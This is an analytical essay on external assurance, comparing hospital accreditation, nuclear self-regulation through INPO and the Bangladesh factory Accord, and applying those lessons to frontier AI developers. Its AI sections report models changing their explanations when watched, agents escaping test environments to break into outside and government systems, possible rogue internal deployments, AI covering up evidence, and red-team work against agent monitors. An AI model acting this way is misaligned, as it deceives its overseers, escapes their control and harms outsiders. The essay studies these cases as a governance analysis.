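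They thought the likely reason was that the fixed price for hip and knee operations was too low. If the hospital in the example received £3,900 for an operation that cost £4,000, it would lose £100 on every extra patient, so attracting more patients by improving quality would add to its losses. A fixed price therefore encourages quality only if it is higher than the cost of treating another patient.

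### Conditions that the three levers needed

Payment terms, published ratings and competition all needed a measure on which hospitals could still improve and which was closely linked to what patients care about. The later study of American bonuses found that early adopters started with better scores on recommended treatment, but the gap had closed by the end, presumably because hospitals were reaching the top of the scale. Once nearly every hospital scores close to 100%, a buyer cannot use the measure to tell a good hospital from an average one.

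Risk adjustment needs honest records as well as detailed ones. A hospital that records more of its patients' other illnesses makes them look sicker, so the model predicts more deaths and the hospital's adjusted death rate looks better. Some Advancing Quality hospitals invested in coding patients' illnesses. But among the patients outside the scheme whom Britteon and colleagues studied, the average number of recorded illnesses rose by 0.7 in both the north-west and the rest of England, so better coding in the north-west is unlikely to have distorted that comparison.

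The buyer's ability to switch providers mattered in some settings but not others. Patients in an English town with one hospital could hardly create competition, however high the fixed price. In Afghanistan, the ministry could refuse to extend a contract, but some interviewees saw little real competition for contracts, and provincial officials said that contractors relaxed once their contracts had been extended. Wisconsin's hospitals improved even though few patients left, so a threat to reputation can sometimes prompt improvement without a threat to income.

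A measure is easiest to game when the organisation being measured decides which cases count. One remedy is to measure outcomes for everyone who needed care, not only those who received it, as Dranove and colleagues did. A surgeon can lower a bypass death rate by refusing a dangerous case, but if that patient came in with a heart attack and dies, the death still counts in the heart attack figures. Pennsylvania later published a report card on heart attack patients too.

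## How the three have compared where all of them operate

Most studies of hospitals examine one kind of pressure at a time, but hospital managers usually face several. An accreditor wants new procedures, an insurer wants lower prices and a newspaper wants to print a ranking. A few researchers have asked managers which of these made them act. Comparisons in nuclear power and garment manufacturing rely instead on investigators' reconstructions of what happened when particular plants and buildings became dangerous.

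### What American hospitals said drove them

Devers, Pham and Liu (2004), in *What Is Driving Hospitals' Patient-Safety Efforts?*, compared three kinds of pressure: regulation (including accreditation), professional initiatives and the market. In 2002 and 2003, interviewers from their research centre asked hospital executives in 12 communities chosen to represent the country about their safety work. The hospitals' main projects were mostly attempts to meet the Joint Commission's requirements. Professional bodies and purchasers had also helped, but less, according to the hospitals.

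The purchasers' main effort was the Leapfrog Group, a coalition formed in 2000 by an association of large companies' chief executives. It asked hospitals to prescribe drugs by computer, staff intensive care units with specialists, and send patients who needed certain risky procedures to hospitals that performed them often. *Leapfrog Patient-Safety Standards are a Stretch for Most Hospitals* (Devers and Liu, 2004) found that few hospitals were close to meeting these standards, although the campaign had raised awareness of them.

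Leapfrog had concentrated its early campaigns on selected regions, including five of the 12 communities. Hospitals in those five had not made significantly more progress than hospitals in the other seven, according to *Leapfrog standards are hard for hospitals to meet*, a news report on the study. Many hospitals said that local employers and health plans gave them little financial reason to comply. Doctors also resisted changes that they thought would reduce their autonomy or income, and one interviewee said that pushing them too hard on safety was among the fastest ways for a chief executive to lose the job.

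The Joint Commission's higher ranking does not establish that accreditors are more powerful than buyers, because its demands were also cheaper to meet. Its first national safety goals, which took effect in January 2003, included checking two pieces of identification before giving a patient a drug. Leapfrog wanted computerised prescribing, which one consultancy estimated at the time would cost a 500-bed hospital about $8 million. If the demands had been swapped, the hospitals might have ranked the two organisations differently. The timing also favoured the Joint Commission, since its new goals arrived while the interviews were under way.

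Self-report is a further weakness. Auditors in the European project that Suñol and colleagues described asked hospitals for evidence to support their factual answers to 14 of the survey questions, as Lombarts, Rupp and colleagues (2009) reported in *Application of quality improvement strategies in 389 European hospitals*. The evidence matched the answers more than 90% of the time on seven questions, between 70% and 90% on six, and less than 70% on one. That is reasonably good, but an auditor can check whether a hospital has an infection committee, not why the hospital set it up. Executives may name the accreditor because its demands are the ones they have to document.

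Some of the Joint Commission's admirers have also become less enthusiastic. In 2004, a writer for the Society of Hospital Medicine called it the most important driver of hospital safety, but later described accreditation as a blunt tool that works for a limited set of procedures and less well for complex activities.

### Insurers, rankings and inspectors in the Netherlands

Dutch hospitals face stronger commercial pressure than the American hospitals did in 2003. Since 2006, Dutch health insurers have negotiated with hospitals over quality and price, and they can refuse to buy a type of care that falls below their standards. A state inspectorate can also close a department, and accreditation has become a practical necessity.

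Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of environmental conditions on safety management in hospitals*, interviewed 48 managers and safety staff at five Dutch hospitals in 2013 and 2014. Each pressure worked differently:

- **Insurers** got compliance because hospitals needed the money. But hospitals found that insurers cared mostly about cost. One safety officer said insurers stress quality and then "negotiate till there is no meat left on the bone".
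- **Rankings** embarrassed people. A manager explained that doctors don't like having to account at a birthday party for their hospital's 88th place in a top 100.
- **Accreditors** got everything in order for the visit. After they left, according to a nurse manager, "everything collapses into a heap again".
- **The inspectorate** could demand improvements within a month and close a department that didn't make them.

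The insurers' two demands conflict, because a hospital that accepts a lower price has less to spend on the safety work the same insurer requires. Two of the five hospitals had put their finances first, and a manager at one said money and budget cuts took up 90% of their time.

Hospitals complied fully when staff thought a requirement addressed a real danger. They accepted a compulsory pause for checks before surgery, for example, because it addressed a known weakness. When staff saw little point in a requirement, hospitals often wrote the policy but left practice largely unchanged. One manager refused to write a checklist for inserting a type of catheter because the department had had no cases of sepsis for years.

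The most dramatic change came from a television programme that used a hidden camera to expose hygiene problems at one hospital. A nurse manager there called the exposure terrible but credited it with an enormous change in culture. The damage to the hospital's reputation was market pressure in a broad sense, though no insurer or ranking had caused it.

The Dutch study is better evidence of how hospitals respond to pressure than of how much each pressure achieves. It covers five hospitals, excludes university medical centres and doesn't measure whether any of the responses prevented harm.

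### What the WHO and OECD reviews concluded

*What Are the Best Strategies for Ensuring Quality in Hospitals?* (Øvretveit, 2003), a review for the World Health Organization's European office, found no basis for recommending one strategy over the others on effectiveness, cost or ease of use.

Sixteen years later, the OECD and the WHO-hosted European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies published *Improving Healthcare Quality in Europe* (Busse, Klazinga and colleagues, 2019). It assessed accreditation, public reporting and payment for quality in separate chapters. Accreditation had better evidence than certification or government supervision, though mainly for effects on how hospitals work. Public reporting might slightly reduce deaths, but the evidence was weak. Payment for quality had small effects on treatment, clearer in family medicine than in hospitals. The book recommended combining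 strategies and didn't name a single best one.

These judgements draw on the same kinds of studies as the outcome research on accreditation and the trials of payment terms. Those studies covered different hospitals, periods and measures, so the judgements can't be compared directly. If an accreditation study measures completed procedures and a payment study measures deaths, for example, the two can't show which method is better.

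### Nuclear power

The US nuclear industry is the favourite example of people who think companies can police each other. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within the year, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They gave it significant authority over operations and training, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

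#### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the fullest account of how the system developed. It combines elements of accreditation, insurance and reputation:

1. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits a plant. They watch operators at work as well as reading records.
2. INPO gives the plant a numerical rating. It keeps the report confidential from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn how each other's plants have done.
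3. The rating affects what the plant pays for insurance and the cover it can get, according to a slide presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.
4. If a company doesn't respond, INPO takes the matter to its board of directors. The presentation lists changes of leadership and even a plant shutdown as possible results.
5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has its own inspectors and can fine a plant or order it to close.

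INPO also accredits training programmes, and the NRC accepts that accreditation as a way to meet its own training rules. This arrangement resembles deemed status for hospitals.

INPO's independence is less complete than its supporters suggest. James Ellis, who once ran it, listed independence from its board and members among its strengths. But members elect the board, which at one time consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. When some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, senior executives reviewed that authority and strengthened it, but they could just as well have weakened it.

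They had a reason not to, because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage exceeds the insurance of the plant that had the accident, every reactor owner must contribute, currently up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe

$$20 \times \$158\text{ million} \approx \$3.2\text{ billion}$$

for an accident at a plant it had never entered. Jack Devanney, a blogger who favours replacing much nuclear regulation, credits this "suicide pact" with creating INPO. That explanation is doubtful, because in 1979 the maximum was only $5 million per reactor. Fear that another accident would end the industry probably mattered more.

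#### Two plants in trouble

INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned from a tip that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. Senior executives left in 1988, the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, and the plant reopened in 1989.

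INPO had recognised the bad management before the regulator acted, but its private warnings hadn't been enough. Rees used the case to show that INPO depends on the NRC, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation would predict.

The second case was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking boric acid ate a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. Workers found the hole in March 2002 during an inspection for cracks that the NRC had demanded at plants of this kind. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC inspectors stationed at the plant had prevented the damage, and the NRC had let the owner delay the inspection by about six weeks. The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost the owner roughly $600 million.

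#### How much credit INPO deserves

US reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now average less than one. INPO may have contributed a good deal to this decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities learned from experience. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities most of the credit and divides the rest among INPO, the industry's insurer and other bodies.

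Market pressure may have helped as well. From the late 1990s, some states broke up their electricity monopolies, and many nuclear plants passed to owners that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and some measures improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. A plausible reason is that owners lose revenue when a plant shuts down unexpectedly.

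The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. Its co-chair wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that the industry needed effective government oversight to reduce its risks adequately, but that oversight alone wouldn't reduce them as far as possible.

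The commission saw similarities between the nuclear and oil industries. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that both depend on government permission to operate and on the reputation of their worst performers. But oil companies compete harder and guard their technology more closely than nuclear utilities do, so they have more to lose by letting a rival's engineers inspect their operations.

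### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. An engineer said it was unsafe, and a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. The factories ordered their workers back the next morning. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

Auditors had already visited at least two of the factories under a voluntary scheme that European brands used to check working conditions. The organisation behind the scheme said afterwards that its audits didn't cover the structure of buildings. The auditors could therefore have done everything the brands asked and still missed the most serious danger.

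Before the collapse, unions had proposed a binding agreement on fire and building safety, but only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed it. Cost was one objection, and at a 2011 meeting representatives of Walmart and Gap had argued that it wasn't financially feasible for brands to pay for safety repairs. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands joined the new Accord on Fire and Building Safety. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead.

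| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 brands and two global union federations | Fewer than 30 companies |
| Control | Equal numbers of brand and union representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | A board with company representatives and outside members; no unions as parties |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 650 active near the end |
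| Who could enforce members' promises | Unions as well as brands, through binding arbitration | The companies themselves |
| Brands' duty on repair costs | Make sure that factories could afford repairs, for example through prices, loans or grants | No general duty to pay; some companies offered loans |

#### What the inspections found and fixed

By October 2014, the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, or about 72 per factory. They recommended that 17 factories stop production because the buildings might not be strong enough. Many of the other faults were basic, such as exits that workers couldn't open quickly.

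Inspectors found faults much faster than factories fixed them. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, 2015) reports that the Accord, the Alliance and the government had carried out 3,425 inspections, but that only eight factories had passed a final inspection.

Repairs later sped up. When the Accord's first five-year term ended in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the faults it had identified. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December, and said 428 factories had finished their repair plans.

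These figures don't show that the Alliance did better. The Alliance's figure is from seven months after the Accord's, and the Accord's rate later passed 90% too. The Accord also covered more than twice as many factories. Several hundred factories supplied members of both schemes, so a single repair could count toward both rates.

Both schemes also cut off factories that refused to make repairs, which removes the worst cases from the average. The Alliance had suspended about 180. If 650 active factories had made 93% of their repairs and the 180 suspended ones had made half of theirs, and all had similar numbers of faults, the overall rate would be

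$$\frac{650 \times 93\% + 180 \times 50\%}{830} \approx 84\%.$$

Neither scheme inspected for every hazard. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord's inspections didn't include boilers at the time.

#### Who made the factories pay

In both schemes, the main day-to-day pressure on factories was the threat of losing orders. A factory that refused repairs could lose all of a scheme's members as customers, rather than just one brand that a competitor might replace. A review panel could also use the Bangladeshi government's power to close a building that engineers thought was in immediate danger.

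Factory owners paid most of the repair costs, which the Alliance put at an average of about $250,000 per factory. The Accord promised owners more support, but its terms on costs left brands a lot of room to argue about what a factory could afford.

The unions tested that promise by taking two brands to arbitration in 2016. Both cases settled, the second for $2.3 million in January 2018. Of that, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 each. That is much less than $250,000, but the Alliance gave workers' representatives no comparable way to make a brand pay.

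The repair rates don't settle whether a binding agreement works better than a company-led one, so the strongest argument for the binding agreement is about who can enforce it.

### What can't be separated

This table sets out who did what in each case.

| Case | Who found the problem | What compelled the repair | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2002–2003 | Hospital staff and the accreditor | Mainly the need to stay accredited | Hospitals, with little help from purchasers |
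| Dutch hospitals | Staff, accreditors, the inspectorate and, in one case, a television crew | Fear of closure, lost insurance contracts or public embarrassment | Hospitals, while insurers pressed them on price |
| Peach Bottom | INPO found weak management; a tip told the NRC about the sleeping operators | The NRC's shutdown order, then pressure from INPO | The plant's owner |
| Davis-Besse | Workers, in an inspection the NRC had demanded | The NRC, which decided when the plant could reopen | The plant's owner |
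| Rana Plaza | A local engineer, the day before the collapse | Nothing | Workers, with their lives; donors later raised $30 million in compensation |
| The Accord | Independent engineers | A contract among brands and unions, and the loss of orders | Mostly factory owners, with some money from brands |
| The Alliance | Engineers approved by the scheme | The loss of orders | Mostly factory owners, some with loans |

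It's tempting to give each arrangement a share of the credit, but the shares may not exist. Suppose that a fault gets repaired only if someone finds it and someone forces the owner to act. Without an outside inspector, people find 10% of faults, and with one they find 60%. Without a powerful buyer, owners repair 20% of the faults found, and with one they repair 90%. The share of all faults repaired is then:

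| | No powerful buyer | Powerful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside inspector** | 2% | 9% |
| **Outside inspector** | 12% | 54% |

Adding the inspector raises repairs by 10 percentage points if there is no powerful buyer and by 45 points if there is one. A researcher who studied only places with powerful buyers would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of inspection elsewhere.

Real cases rarely cover all four combinations of two mechanisms (both, either one alone, or neither). Every US nuclear plant has both INPO and the NRC, so nobody can observe what INPO would achieve without a regulator. In Bangladesh, the audits before 2013 and the schemes after it differed in almost everything: what inspectors looked for, who saw the results, who could enforce repairs and how frightened the brands were.

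Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared garment workers with other Bangladeshi workers before and after the collapse. They estimated that working conditions improved by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. But their estimate combines the effects of the Accord, the Alliance, a higher minimum wage and retailers' reactions to the disaster, so it can't show whether the contract, the inspections or the bad publicity caused the improvement.

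## Whether the conditions hold for AI developers

Nuclear inspectors and Bangladesh's factory engineers got results when someone could force repairs. Payment terms worked best where results were easy to count. This table compares frontier developers with hospitals and nuclear plants on seven such conditions.

| Condition | Hospitals | Nuclear plants | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standards | Yes: accreditors' standards and Medicare's conditions | Yes: federal rules and industry standards | No: many partial standards, none for the whole company |
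| Measurable outcomes | Partly: deaths and infections are common, but depend on how ill patients are | Partly: unplanned shutdowns are countable, meltdowns too rare | Barely: test scores may not predict behaviour in use |
| Assessor access | Yes: wards, records and staff | Yes: control rooms, records and staff | Varies: each company sets its own terms |
| Enough qualified assessors | Yes | Yes: utilities lend experienced staff | No: a few small groups |
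| Costly penalty for failing | Yes, but rarely used | Yes: fines, closure, dearer insurance | In the EU on paper; none under the White House accord |
| Buyers who bear the harm | Mostly: patients | Partly: neighbours would bear much of it | Partly: outsiders would bear the worst of it |
| Buyers able to go elsewhere | For planned care in cities | Rarely | Yes |

Frontier developers clearly meet only the last condition, and customers who can leave easily may use that freedom to demand speed rather than safety.

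### No standard for the whole company

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects. It found that companies don't know which standards to follow or which firms to hire to check that they comply. A body that writes a new standard adds to this confusion. It can avoid that by copying an existing standard, but then that standard's faults become harder to remove.

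The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for managing AI in any organisation that develops, provides or uses it. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter external audit each year.

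The standard doesn't specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, how much risk is too much, or when to stop a training run or a release. The developer decides these things and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Two developers could therefore both hold certificates even if one delays any model that helps with biological weapons and the other accepts that risk after a documented review.

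Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its models still got into other parties' systems from test environments in 2026. The standard behind the certificate sets no specific rules for containing a model during a test, so these incidents don't mean the auditors made a mistake.

Brundage and colleagues sorted the risks an audit should cover into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They judged that the EU's code of practice fully covers the first three and partly covers the fourth. But the code lets each company decide who checks its risk management, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

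No recognised standard covers a developer's whole safety practice. Gomez and colleagues found that developers hold security certificates and commission tests of particular models, but saw little evidence that anyone assures their governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared existing AI governance schemes and found none that combined basic governance requirements, independently verified evidence of good results and a signal that buyers could use.

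### What assessors can measure and see

AI assessors mostly have test results to work with, whereas hospital inspectors can count infections. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as assessors move from testing a model to testing a whole system or a group of agents.

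In one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, the share of runs with misaligned behaviour fell from 18.8% for an earlier model to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and in tests of whether it could evade oversight, it changed its explanations when it recognised that someone was watching. The lower figure may reflect better behaviour, but an assessor would have more trouble confirming that.

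Outside evaluators' access is improving unevenly. Most can still only send a model questions and read its answers, but a few get much more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR says the companies could approve which confidential evidence it published but had no editorial control. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted by CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

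New technology can settle some disputes over secrecy. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Brundage, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google couldn't read and without seeing the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted prompts and the weights were combined inside secure hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The method protects both sides' secrets in a model test, but it can't show whether managers overruled a safety team.

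Assessors also have to protect what they learn. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is an attractive target because it is a small organisation that holds confidential information from four rival companies.

### Too few assessors and too few clients

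Funding for assessment has grown quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round. Large consultancies have also entered the field, including Accenture through its AI business, Faculty.

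People are harder to find. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is short of talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put its staff at around 35 and its advertised salaries at up to $503,000, and CNBC later reported fewer than 50 full-time employees. Suppose that each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted a team of six embedded assessors. Together, the teams would need

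$$6 \times 6 = 36\text{ people},$$

which is most of METR's staff, and METR also studies AI capabilities and investigates incidents.

The companies are far larger than METR. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had more than 11,000 employees, of whom 373 worked full time on safety. Three of the companies said the safety figure was too low. Even if it's right, the four companies' safety staff outnumber METR's whole staff by more than seven to one.

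The new commercial entrants fill only part of the gap. Vals AI builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. These tests help buyers choose a product, but buyers learn little from them about how its developer stores model weights. Faculty's work at Anthropic goes further, but Anthropic is paying for it directly, and Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from a shared pool or governments.

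An assessor depends more on each client when it has only a few. If all clients paid the same fee, an accreditor with 5,000 hospitals would lose 0.02% of its income when one left, while an AI assessor with three developers would lose a third. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warned that small assessors can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. They cited Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron and earned millions in consulting fees from it.

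Having few developers also makes it hard to learn whether audits work. Imagine that each of six developers has a 20% chance of a serious incident every year, and that audits halve it. Over five years, the expected number of incidents falls from six to three. But even if audits did nothing, the chance of three or fewer incidents would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{30}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{30-k} \approx 12\%.$$

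Hospital studies could compare thousands of hospitals and millions of patients, and still struggled to detect modest effects. Five years of data on AI developers would therefore probably leave the question open, and by then the developers would be selling very different systems.

### Models that change faster than the audit

A hospital accredited for three years will have much the same wards and equipment at the end. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about ten would come out in the same three years.

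An audit that starts on a model's release day uses up much of the model's life. If the model is replaced after 110 days, a six-week audit and a 90-day audit leave the finding current for

$$\frac{110 - 42}{110} \approx 62\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{110 - 90}{110} \approx 18\%$$

of that time, respectively. Starting before release helps, and METR evaluated both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before they came out. But its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after it had already published its evaluation of the newer Opus 5.5.

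Rapid change matters less when assessing a company than when assessing its models. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit by how quickly their findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and the methods for getting around their safeguards keep changing. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, last longer. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest and need the least specialised knowledge to produce.

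That supports the plan by Brundage and colleagues to review governance only once or twice a year, which would free scarce AI specialists to review new models. But governance at AI companies is less stable than the plan assumes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. An accreditor would need to hear about such changes when they happen, just as it would about a new model.

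### Danger before there is a customer

An AI developer could cause harm before it sells a model, whereas a hospital can't harm patients before it admits them. The developer uses its most capable models internally, often for months before selling them, and those models may write code, run experiments or operate the company's computers.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, based on work in February and March 2026, examined what harmful actions AI agents could take inside a company, why they might try, and whether the company's controls would give them the opportunity. According to the summary in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against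 a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Contracts and market pressure have little effect before a model is offered to customers. A customer can't inspect a model it hasn't bought, and may not even know that the model exists. Most outside assessments also miss this stage, because assessors usually look at products close to release. Two exceptions are METR's assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. In each, METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found new weaknesses.

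An assessor of internal AI use would rely on records, as hospital surveyors do, but AI systems, unlike hospital patients, might be able to alter the records about them. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. An assessor would therefore have to check which people or AI systems could alter the logs before relying on them.

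### Harm outside the contract

Bad hospital care mostly harms patients, who are the hospital's customers. Customers of AI developers also bear some harm, for example when an agent deletes their files. But with the failures that worry safety researchers most, more of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

In 2026, AI agents escaped from their companies' training environments and broke into outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models also got into computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. The owners of those systems were not taking part in the tests, so no contract for the tests gave them any say in the safeguards.

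Nuclear accidents also harm outsiders, but US law makes every reactor owner share the cost of a large one, and the regulator can close a plant. The comparable measures for AI are weaker. The White House accord has no penalty for a company that misses its deadlines (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The European Commission has had the power to impose large fines since August, but before then Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, wrote that the EU's AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce its safety standards. Founders Pledge was raising money for non-profits to help with that work, so it had a reason to stress the gap.

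One of those non-profits, FAR.AI, got Google to change Gemini without any power to punish the company. It found that in some tests Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A company may well fix an embarrassing fault in a product if the repair costs little, but delaying a major release costs much more.

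### Why AI might be easier to assure

The small number of leading AI developers could help assessors. METR examined four of them in one exercise, whereas accreditors need thousands of visits to cover American hospitals. An assessor could learn each company's systems well, compare them and pass on what worked.

The companies also share a reputation. Brundage and colleagues point out that the Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry, and that China's 2008 milk scandal made people distrust other producers for years. This shared reputation gives careful developers a reason to police careless ones, as nuclear operators do through peer review. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models for safety problems.

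Finally, developers depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware observes that whoever controls the flow of chips also controls the flow of leading AI models. Nvidia, the main supplier, has signed the White House accord. If it sold chips only to developers that passed an audit, it could put the same kind of pressure on them that clothing brands put on Bangladeshi factories.

The first argument is the most convincing. Six companies are much easier to visit than 5,000 hospitals, which partly makes up for the shortage of assessors. But some important developers are outside the group, including the Chinese companies that release powerful open models.

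Shared reputation is a weaker incentive in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear utilities mostly had their own territories, so they lost little by showing each other their control rooms. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one may send business to another. Customers can also switch to open models, which Mozilla estimated were just over four months behind the leading American models, according to Tom's Hardware.

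Nvidia would lose sales by refusing to supply a developer, and the accord doesn't provide for this. Even if it refused, chips already in data centres would keep working, and Google designs its own chips. A government could enforce audits by controlling the supply of chips, but the pressure would then come from the state, as it ultimately does in the nuclear power industry.

### A developer that passes its audit

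A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue. An outside auditor spends several months reading its internal documents, sampling test logs, reviewing past release decisions and interviewing staff across the company. An audit that deep would roughly match AAL-2, the second of the four AI Assurance Levels. In March, the auditor reports that the developer follows its safety framework, including a promise to test every new model for eight weeks before release. In May, the developer's largest customer, which brings in $500 million of profit a year, says it will move to a rival unless it gets the next model within three weeks.

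The customer can credibly threaten to switch developers, because rivals sell similar models. Its contract may require eight weeks of testing, but the customer can waive that requirement. Shorter testing raises the chance that the model's agents will break into someone else's systems from 1% to 3%. Outsiders would bear most of that harm, and there's a 97% chance that no break-in happens and the customer concludes that longer testing would have been a waste of time.

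The audit doesn't ensure that the developer keeps to eight weeks either. No standard requires eight weeks, so the developer could change its framework to say three and pass the next audit by keeping to that. If it breaks the existing framework instead, the auditor may not find out until the next review. An auditor that does find out could suspend its favourable finding, but it might then lose one of its three clients.

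Under the White House accord, the decision would go no further than a committee of the company's own board. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, less than a year's profit from the customer. If the developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, an order to withdraw the model there would be a stronger deterrent, because it would put up to $2.5 billion of yearly sales at risk.

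Other customers could also change the decision. Suppose customers who bring in $1.2 billion of profit a year can leave under their contracts if the auditor suspends its finding, and the developer expects to lose half of that profit if this happens. Releasing early would then cost the developer $600 million to keep $500 million, so it would do better to finish the tests. This works only if the auditor is sure to learn of the change before release, can afford to report it, and tells those customers promptly.
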